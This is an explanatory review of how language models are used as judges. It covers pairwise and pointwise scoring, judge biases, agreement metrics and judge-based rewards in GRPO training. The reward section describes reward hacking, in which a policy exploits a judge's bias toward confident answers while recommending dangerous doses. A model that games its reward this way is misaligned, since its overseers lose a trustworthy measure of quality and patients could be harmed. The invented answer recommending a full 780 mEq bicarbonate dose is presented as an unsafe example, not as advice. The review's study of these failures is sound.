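# Design choices for LLM judges: pairwise comparison, pointwise scoring, rubrics, reference answers and reasoning

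## How language models are used as judges, and the biases they show

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to write replies to prompts. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, credits MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions with human verdicts, with popularizing LLM judges. On that benchmark, GPT-4's verdicts matched people's preferences more than 80% of the time. LLM judges are attractive mostly because they cost less than human reviewers. Medical benchmarks now compare several models on thousands of cases, and Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, consider human review untenable at that scale.

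According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a judge's prompt typically contains the user's question, one or more candidate answers, the criteria to apply and sometimes a reference answer. The same model can therefore grade medical advice in one call and a poem in the next, though rewording the prompt may change its verdict. A reward model is more specialised. Developers train it on records of which answers people preferred, and this training data fixes the standards it applies. It returns a number, usually without an explanation.

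LLM judges are used in evaluation, where their verdicts decide how models rank on a benchmark, and in training, where a model learns from their scores. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, for example, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score sixteen answers to every training prompt, and used those scores to update the model that wrote the answers. A judge's mistakes in evaluation mislead the benchmark's readers, but mistakes in training do more harm because the model adapts to them.

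### Five design choices

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to one prompt and says which is better, or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, which some papers call absolute scoring or direct assessment, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score. With a rubric, the judge grades an answer against a set of criteria, usually weighted, each of which the answer meets or fails. With a reference answer, the judge also sees an answer taken as good and uses it as a standard. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, because it was prompted or trained to.

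A judge can't use both pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring in a single call, but it can combine either one with any of the other three choices: rubrics, reference answers and reasoning. One of Soumik's set-ups combines pairwise comparison with a rubric and reasoning: the judge reasons step by step, scores five criteria from 1 to 5 and then names the better of two answers. A second call repeats this with the answers in the opposite order.

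Some papers use "rubric" for both a checklist, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a scale rubric, which describes what each score means (what earns a 3, what earns a 5). A single pointwise score without a list of criteria is an overall score, often called a Likert score after the psychologist's rating scale. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of detail: one judgment of the whole answer, separate scores for a handful of qualities, and yes-or-no questions about single requirements.

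### A question and two answers

RaR-Medicine, the medical training set that Gunjal and colleagues released, contains a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man with severe acidosis (dangerously acidic blood) in the first four hours. He weighs 65 kg, and his blood has a pH of 7.05, a carbon dioxide pressure of 15 mmHg, 5 mEq/L of bicarbonate and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The base deficit measures how much acid-neutralising base is missing, and a milliequivalent (mEq) is a unit for amounts of dissolved ions.

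The dataset's reference answer multiplies base deficit, body weight and 0.3 to get 780 mEq, the amount for a full correction. It then recommends only about 150 mEq over the first four hours because rapid correction has its own risks. The dataset also includes a rubric for the question. The two answers below are invented.

Answer A: "Give about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. The base deficit is severe, but correct it only in part at first, because overcorrecting quickly can do harm."

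Answer B: "The correct dose is entirely clear. The patient weighs 65 kg, with a pH of 7.05, a PCO2 of 15 mmHg, a bicarbonate of 5 mEq/L and a base deficit of 40 mEq/L. The established formula multiplies the base deficit by the body weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. You should therefore give the full 780 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. This calculation uses the patient's own values and gives exactly the amount he needs, so you can proceed with complete confidence."

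Most of the errors a judge can make are possible on this pair of responses. A gives the right dose by the dataset's standard but shows no working. B shows correct working but ends with advice that could hurt the patient.

### The main biases

A judge has a **position bias** when the order of the answers affects its verdict. For example, it might pick A when A comes first and B when B comes first, choosing the first slot both times regardless of what the answers say. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls this a position flip and finds that verdicts are less reliable on pairs that flip. Across four judges, the verdict in the original order matched the correct label on 60–69% of the pairs that did not flip and on 47–51% of those that did, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

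Newer LLM judges show less position bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers for seven judges. The five current ones changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance explains, while two older OpenAI models changed 21 and 37. This improvement may not extend to every task. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original research design from a copy with a planted flaw, and even strong models often chose correctly in only one order. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was among those with the most visible order effects. When it chose correctly in only one order, its explanation in that order correctly identified the flaw 92% of the time, so the order affected its choice even when it was capable of finding the flaw.

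**Length.** A judge with a length bias, or verbosity bias, gives extra credit for words that add nothing. Adding three sentences on why acidosis matters to Answer A would raise its score, though the advice is the same. Evidence on current models conflicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with any built-in reasoning switched off and found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict. Soumik paired answers with versions about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter) to +1 (always prefers the longer), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

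All three of those models are also among the 21, so the results disagree because the tests differ. A correlation over ordinary pairs mixes the effect of length with the effects of other differences between the answers. Soumik's pairs come closer to isolating length, so they deserve more weight on the narrow question of whether judges favor padded answers. The answer has also changed with newer models. The five current judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalize padding, which is still a bias if the padded answer is better.

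**Confident or flattering style.** A judge with this bias rewards how an answer is written. Answer B's "complete confidence" is no evidence for 780 mEq, but it may raise B's score, and so may an opening that praises the user for an excellent question. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, call such a feature a distractor because it is irrelevant to the criterion the judge has to apply. Adding a distractor doesn't change the answer's quality on that criterion, so if the verdict changes, the distractor caused it. They tested assertive, wordy and sycophantic rewrites on open models from 2024. In one experiment they told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, but verdicts still changed, much more in pairwise comparison than in pointwise scoring.

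Formatting can have the same effect. Soumik gave judges the same content twice, once as plain prose and once with headings and bullet points. Four of five judges chose the formatted version in 73–97% of a sample of 30 pairs, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Lukassen and colleagues had the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice, and current judges switched away from it about as often as older judges had. Current judges also switched away from better answers that contained a made-up citation. Neither result is firm evidence of bias, because the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear, and distrust of an invented source may be good judgment.

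A judge shows **self-preference** when it overrates its own outputs or those of related models. This is hard to measure because a model's answers may really be better. Ansari and colleagues addressed this by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For every answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by its own model from the average rank given by the other seven. If the other models rank an answer fourth on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is +2.

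The average was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers, including the judges whose answers ranked near the bottom. Naming the models made the effect slightly smaller, so it does not depend on labels. A plausible cause, supported by earlier work that Ansari and colleagues cite, is that judges give higher ratings to text that is easy for them to predict, as their own text tends to be.

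Self-preference is also easy to confuse with general leniency. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failed answers may also wrongly pass 30% of every other model's. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) therefore divide the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models. In this example the ratio would be 1, which means no self-preference. If the judge wrongly passed only 20% of the unrelated models' failed answers, the ratio would be 1.5.

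**Leniency and bunched scores** concern how a judge uses its scale. Suppose one judge gives A and B a 9 and an 8, and another gives them a 6 and a 5. The judges agree on the order, but if the pass mark is 7, both A and B pass with the first judge and fail with the second. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Google's Gemma-4-31B gave higher average scores than four other judges on all five qualities they rated.

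LLM judges can also be harsh. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Eleven were harsher than the human raters, and the gap between the most lenient and the harshest model was 219 points. Scores also changed when a model was updated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays an average score 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Anyone comparing scores from before and after such an update would see an apparent decline in student writing that was caused by the change of model.

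When a judge uses only a small part of its scale, answers of very different quality can get the same score. For example, it might give an 8 both to an answer with a safe dose and to one with a dangerous dose. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that answers people had preferred often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected answers scored only slightly lower. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), scores for research-level mathematics clustered near 10 when the judges were Qwen models, while OpenAI's open models used most of the range. In the clinical ratings that *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines, scores cluster in the middle of the scale. A finer scale does not necessarily help. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a judge used about 20 distinct values but still gave tied scores to 67%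 of the pairs of answers to the same prompt.

### How researchers test a judge

The most common test of a judge is how often its verdicts match human verdicts on the same set of pairs. Raw agreement overstates how good the judge is, because two raters who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have. If both raters choose each of two answers half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

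Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it works with any number of raters and with numerical scores. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On a numerical scale, it can weight disagreements by their size, so that a 7 against an 8 counts much less than a 2 against an 8.

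Correcting for chance agreement can lower the figure a good deal. Norman and colleagues found that judges which agreed with people on about 85% of MT-Bench pairs had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance can hardly explain all of that drop, because with three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement is a third and 85% agreement would give a kappa near 0.78. The 85% leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, and if the kappa includes them, they probably account for much of the remaining difference. Judges and people disagree most easily on ties, so a figure that excludes them can overstate agreement.

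Human preference is also an imperfect standard, since people may like Answer B too. Other benchmarks therefore use pairs in which one answer is known to be better. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs, many from mathematics and coding, labelled for objective correctness. The 21 judges of Norman and colleagues differed far more on JudgeBench, where their kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, than on MT-Bench, where they ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at spotting errors, and spotting errors matters more for the bicarbonate question.

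To isolate a bias, which neither kind of test does, researchers make an edit that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the two answers, padding one or rewriting one in a more confident tone. They then count how often the verdict changes. Some verdicts would have changed without the edit, because many judges do not always give the same verdict on the same prompt. Lukassen and colleagues therefore also send the unedited prompt twice and subtract the changes that occur on repetition. If 12 verdicts in 100 change after the edit and 4 change on repetition, the edit accounts for 8.

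The result also depends on which answer is edited. Making the worse answer sound confident can reveal a judge that rewards confidence, but a judge that penalizes confidence goes wrong when the better answer sounds confident. A test that edits only the worse answer would make a judge that penalizes confidence look robust, or even unusually accurate.

Consistency on repeated prompts is useful, but it can't replace these tests. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 for agreement with itself but had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. It favored one slot about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge would favor it half the time. Correlation with human scores can also miss differences between judges. All twelve of Sunkavalli's essay judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, despite the 219 points between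 them.

### Judges as a source of reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, known as the policy, writes answers, and each answer receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-reward ones become more likely. On a verifiable task, a program can supply the reward by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against tests. On a non-verifiable task, such as advice or creative writing, no program can check whether the answer is right. The bicarbonate question is only partly verifiable. A program could search an answer for "150 mEq" but could not check whether the reasons for stopping there make sense. A judge can at least attempt that, so judges supply the reward on such tasks.

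Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and credits an answer for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the critic, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage:

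advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers to the bicarbonate question receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the differences from it are −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. The squared differences add up to 0.08. Dividing by four gives 0.02, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.14. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. This follows the version in *MedLoc-R1* (2026), which divides the sum of squares by the size of the group. Dividing by three instead would give a standard deviation of 0.16 and slightly smaller advantages. Training makes the fourth answer more likely and the first less likely, while the middle two have almost no effect.

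The formula determines which of a judge's faults affect the policy. Constant leniency has no effect, because adding 0.3 to all four rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Bunched scores cause more trouble. If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the rewards are 0.78, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, the advantages are again −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small gaps up to the same size as large ones. A difference of 0.02 due only to tone then has as much influence as a real difference in quality.

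Biases towards length or confidence do not cancel either, since they raise the rewards of some answers in a group and not others. Suppose Answer B has the reward of 0.6 and leads because it sounds confident. Each update then makes confident answers more common in the next group, and the average reward climbs while the doses stay dangerous. This is called reward hacking, where the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. It can happen without any intention on the policy's part if the judge has a consistent bias and training runs for enough rounds.

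## The case for comparing two answers

Two equal scores don't show which bicarbonate answer to trust. A judge that has to pick the better answer must look for a difference between them. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace this argument for pairwise comparison to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one.

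A comparison also needs no calibrated scale. A judge that scores answers one at a time has to use a 7 to mean the same thing across thousands of answers, whereas a judge that compares only has to put two answers in order. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, expected scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes. In Sunkavalli's study, scores dropped between the two Claude Sonnet versions. If every essay's score had dropped by the same amount, the order of any two essays would have stayed the same.

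One answer can also expose a fault in the other. Answer B's arithmetic is correct, so a judge that reads only B may not question the dose. A judge that reads both answers can easily see the conflict between 780 mEq and 150 mEq, and has to decide which amount is safe over four hours.

Human preference data also often consists of comparisons between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a website that Zheng and colleagues set up, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. Researchers can check a judge's comparisons directly against these votes, but they must first convert a judge's scores into comparisons, and equal scores produce a tie.

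The strongest recent evidence for comparison comes from law. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks that lawyers at large firms do, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete each task at three levels of quality by varying its instructions, so they knew the intended ranking in advance. Practicing attorneys then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise judgments. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparing also took less than half as long as rubric scoring, and LLM graders showed the same pattern.

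The gap was much smaller for individual judgments, where comparisons had a win rate of 0.669 and rubrics had 0.542. A single comparison is therefore noisy, and the good ranking comes from combining many. The researchers also tested comparison against one set of rubrics, not against overall scores. Still, the results support the view that experts recognize qualities, such as persuasive force, that they struggle to list in advance. However, a ranking built from comparisons doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer.

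### How a comparison works

Tripathi and colleagues published a typical prompt. It contains the task and two responses, labeled A and B, with instructions to check each response against the criterion and then output A or B for the better response, or C for a tie. The judge must also ignore the order of the responses, their length and the names of the assistants.

Such warnings don't reliably remove position bias, so researchers usually run each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Under the rule that Zheng and colleagues used, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times. On the bicarbonate pair, the rule works like this:

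| Judge's choice with Answer A first | Judge's choice with Answer B first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Answer A | Answer A wins |
| Answer B | Answer B | Answer B wins |
| Answer A | Answer B | Tie: the judge chose the first slot twice |
| Answer B | Answer A | Tie: the judge chose the second slot twice |

A tie is still the wrong result here, since A gives the safer dose, but it does less harm than a win for B. Swapping protects only against position bias, so B can still win in both orders if its confident tone sways the judge.

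Zheng and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. They used hard pairs, in which GPT-3.5 had written both answers to the same question. GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of the pairs, favored whichever answer came first on 30%, and favored whichever came second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Adding three example judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. These figures are for 2023 models judging nearly equal answers, and current judges change their verdicts with the order much less often.

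Calling a tie whenever the two verdicts differ throws away information about how sure the judge was. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) instead averaged the judge's probabilities over the two orders in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Suppose a judge gives Answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second. Zheng and colleagues' rule would produce a tie, while the average is 65%, a mild preference for A.

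On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. With ties and inconsistent verdicts left out, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes, and people agreed with one another on 81%. For first replies, the 85% covers 859 of 1,343 votes. When Zheng and colleagues kept all the votes and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, compared with 33% for guessing.

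With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, whether it compared two answers or scored them separately. With ties included, agreement was 66% for comparison and 60% for separate scoring, so the main gain from comparison on this benchmark was fewer ties. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models, from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Comparison can reveal a small difference, but its verdict is least reliable when the difference is small.

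### From verdicts to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns a set of comparisons into a ranking. It gives each answer, or each model that writes answers, a strength s. The probability that A beats B depends on the gap between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If A and B have equal strengths, A has a 50% chance of beating B. The chance rises to about 73% if A's strength is 1 higher and about 88% if it is 2 higher. Adding 5 to every strength leaves these chances the same, because the formula uses only the gap between strengths. If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 73% win rate means a gap of about 1.

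Suppose a third answer to the bicarbonate question, Answer C, recommends 300 mEq and shows a short calculation. Judges prefer A to C in 73 of 100 comparisons, and C to B equally often. If C's strength is 0, A's is about 1 and B's is about −1. The model predicts that A would beat B 88 times in 100, even though nobody has compared them.

Real results rarely fit so neatly, so researchers find the strengths that make the recorded wins most probable. Xu and colleagues found that the estimates improve with fractional wins, where a 65% preference for A counts as 0.65 of a win for A and 0.35 for its opponent. Many leaderboards convert the strengths to Elo, the chess rating system, in which a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 is about 174 points. Win rates can also serve as rewards in training.

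### The number of pairs and circular preferences

Comparing every answer with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n answers, so doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the work. Gunjal and colleagues scored sixteen answers per prompt. Comparing all 120 pairs of those answers in both orders would take 240 calls, while scoring each answer once takes 16.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, compares every model with one fixed baseline model instead of with every other model. This assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to C and C to B, it also prefers A to B. Judges sometimes violate this assumption, and their preferences form a cycle with no best answer. For example, a judge might prefer A to C because A's 150 mEq is safer than C's 300, C to B because 300 is safer than B's 780, and B to A because B shows its working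 and A doesn't.

Tripathi and colleagues looked for intransitive preferences in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several models' answers to each prompt. They varied the order of the answers to limit position bias. They found intransitive preferences in 10.8% of samples when Meta's Llama-3-8B was the judge, and in 7.6% with the larger Llama-3-70B. When the judges assessed only instruction-following, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%, perhaps because a narrower criterion makes judges less likely to switch reasons between pairs.

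On AlpacaEval prompts, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo had circular preferences among three models' answers (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in 21–23% of cases, whichever models it compared. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was about 4% when the first and last models were far apart and the middle one clearly beat the last, and 8.5% when all three were close. Position bias explains part of this. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, changing the order of the answers changed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts. But GPT-4-Turbo also had circular preferences on prompts where order made no difference, which suggests that it judged different pairs on different qualities.

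Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over both orders of the answers produced 17–44% fewer circular preferences than assigning the order at random. Circular preferences became more common when the judge could declare ties. They also became more common when it was asked to reason in writing, although this reduced position bias. Both judges date from 2023. Circular preferences may be rarer in current judges because position bias has fallen, but a judge with less position bias could still use different reasons for different pairs.

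These inconsistencies matter for rankings that depend on a baseline. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same place throughout. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o in direct comparison, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time, so a ranking with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline would put GPT-4-Turbo ahead.

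Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit. With a correction for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. The Kendall correlation is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. For 20 models, which make 190 pairs, the improvement means four more pairs match the human order, a small gain for a large increase in comparisons.

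A tournament with fewer comparisons did almost as well. It matches a new model against opponents near its estimated strength, so joining a leaderboard of 20 takes about 5 opponents instead of 19. Neither tournament makes the judge consistent. If A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each 73 times in 100, every answer wins half its comparisons and the Bradley-Terry strengths are equal. *ELSPR* (2025) proposes making the judge more consistent by removing circular preferences from its training data.

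### Judging research proposals

Comparison doesn't help much if the judge can't recognize quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, where experts often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

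The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so this result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. They got this figure by drawing each proposal's score at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the one who set the label. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

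Judging both proposals together worked little better than scoring them separately. Fable 5's separate scores ranked the preferred proposal higher in 58% of pairs. This is only weak evidence against comparison, because the benchmark leaves out the close pairs where comparison should help most. Swapping the order of the proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so the researchers averaged over both orders.

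Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models gave the prompt too much weight. Removing the prompt raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Judges normally compare two answers to the same prompt, so this weakness matters outside the benchmark too, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

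Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks, but both scored near chance on the proposals. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, but with only 92 pairs, that doesn't show that the model judges worse than chance.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and had no web search. The objection has some support, since Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest. But Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more effort at both comparing proposals and scoring them one at a time.

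## The case for scoring each answer on its own

Fable 5 ordered the research proposals almost as well by scoring them separately as by comparing them. When accuracy is that close, pointwise scoring has several advantages. It needs fewer calls, because each new answer adds only one. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), rating exchanges from 0 to 10 took 2,400 calls, and comparing them in pairs took 32,000. Scores also can't form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

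A pointwise judge also sees only one answer at a time, so it can't favor the first or second position, and a confident rival can't make an answer look hesitant by contrast. This may partly explain why distractors changed pointwise verdicts much less than pairwise ones in the experiment by Tripathi and colleagues.

A score can also show that every answer is bad. Suppose the only candidates are Answer B, with 780 mEq, and Answer C, with 300 mEq. A pairwise judge would probably pick C even though it is twice the dataset's dose, while a pointwise judge with a pass mark can reject both. Equal scores are also informative, because a tie at 9 calls for a different decision than a tie at 2.

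An absolute score matters wherever someone has to act on a single answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modeling and educational feedback among the uses that need absolute judgments. A student who asks whether a proof is correct learns little from hearing that it is better than a classmate's. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which a pointwise judge checks each step a software agent takes before the agent continues, often with no second candidate to compare.

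### Reading a score from the model

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. When a prompt asks for a score from 1 to 9, each digit gets some of that probability. The usual method takes the most likely digit, called the mode. The alternative is the mean, or expected score, which weights each score x by its probability p(x):

expected score = sum of x × p(x)

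Suppose a judge scores the two bicarbonate answers separately, with these probabilities:

| Answer | p(7) | p(8) | p(9) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7 | 7.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7 | 7.5 |

The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so only the mean ranks A higher. Getting this extra information requires no further calls to the model. If some probability falls on tokens that aren't scores, the weighted sum has to be divided by the total probability of the valid scores.

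The method needs access to token probabilities, which companies often restrict. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used a scale of 1 to 9 because some models split two-digit numbers into two tokens. GPT-4o returned only 20 probabilities for each text, and for more than 90% of texts these left out at least one of the nine digits. The missing digits were unlikely ones, and the results were comparable to those from open models.

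### How much the mean helps

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode and the mean on four judges. One was GPT-4o and the others were small open models, including Prometheus-2-7B, which its developers trained specifically for judging. The test pairs were 2,985 from RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning, and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for giving the better answer the higher score and half a point for a tie. These are the accuracies for pointwise scoring without written reasoning, in percent:

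| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 88.0 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 79.3 | 71.9 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7 | 72.1 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 81.6 |

Counting pairwise formats and prompts that asked for reasoning, the mean won 92 of 120 comparisons.

Ties explain most of the gain. With the mode, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean favored the right answer in 72% of those pairs. A tie counts as half correct, so going from 50% to 72% on 17% of the pairs adds about 3.7 percentage points of accuracy, close to the 4 points in the table. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

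Even on a scale of 1 to 99, taking the mode still tied 20% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 24% with Llama. Models tend to give round numbers, so many answers end up with the same few scores. When Wang and colleagues instead rounded the mean to the nearest whole number, the longer scale cut ties from 16% to 3% for GPT-4o and from 26% to 7% for Llama.

They also tested a cautious version of the mean, which subtracts a penalty when a judge assigns some probability to scores well below it. This version was slightly more accurate on RewardBench, at 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama. It suits the bicarbonate question, where even a small chance that the dose is dangerous should count heavily.

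Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a score (chain-of-thought prompting) narrowed the score distributions. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. A judge that is only 60% inclined to call Answer B's dose unsafe may write "unsafe" and then score the answer as if that were certain. The mean is then close to the mode, so using it adds little.

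Removing the explanation raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 6.5 points when the mean was used as the score and 1.4 points when the mode was used. With the mean, GPT-4o improved by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the three small models. The study used one short chain-of-thought prompt per format and models from 2024, so it provides little evidence about judges trained to reason at length.

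Even with the mean, whether pointwise scoring beat pairwise comparison depended on the judge. GPT-4o reached 90.5% on RewardBench when it picked the better of two answers and 88.0% when it scored each separately. Llama reached 79.3% with separate scores and at most 76.8% with either pairwise format. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend comparison for large judges and pointwise scoring for small ones, perhaps because a model must be more capable to make good use of a second answer.

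### Bunched scores and lost differences

The most serious objection to pointwise scoring is that scores bunch together. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer, with ties broken at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have achieved. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, so much of the apparent agreement was about which prompts had good answers in general.

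GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had scored equally. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. When GPT-5 compared answers that it had scored equally but whose reference scores differed, it chose the better one 78.5% of the time.

One way to reduce ties is to score each answer several times and average the scores. With five scores per answer, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy at picking the best answer rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation, rescoring only the two leading answers when their scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy with about 8 calls per prompt instead of 20.

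The advantage of comparison is also less certain with more than two answers. In small tests that compared all six pairs of four answers, pointwise scoring captured more of the possible improvement (26% against 12% with GPT-4.1-mini, and 80% against 69% with GPT-5) and used less than half as many tokens. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, comparison did better, 51% to 21%. Neither result is conclusive, because the small tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts and almost none of the prompts in the larger analysis had all six comparisons.

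A stronger judge doesn't necessarily spread its scores more evenly. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges on descriptions of simulated landings. The stronger judge was more accurate than the weaker one at ranking groups of descriptions but less accurate at scoring them. The stronger judge gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so about half of the pairs tied.

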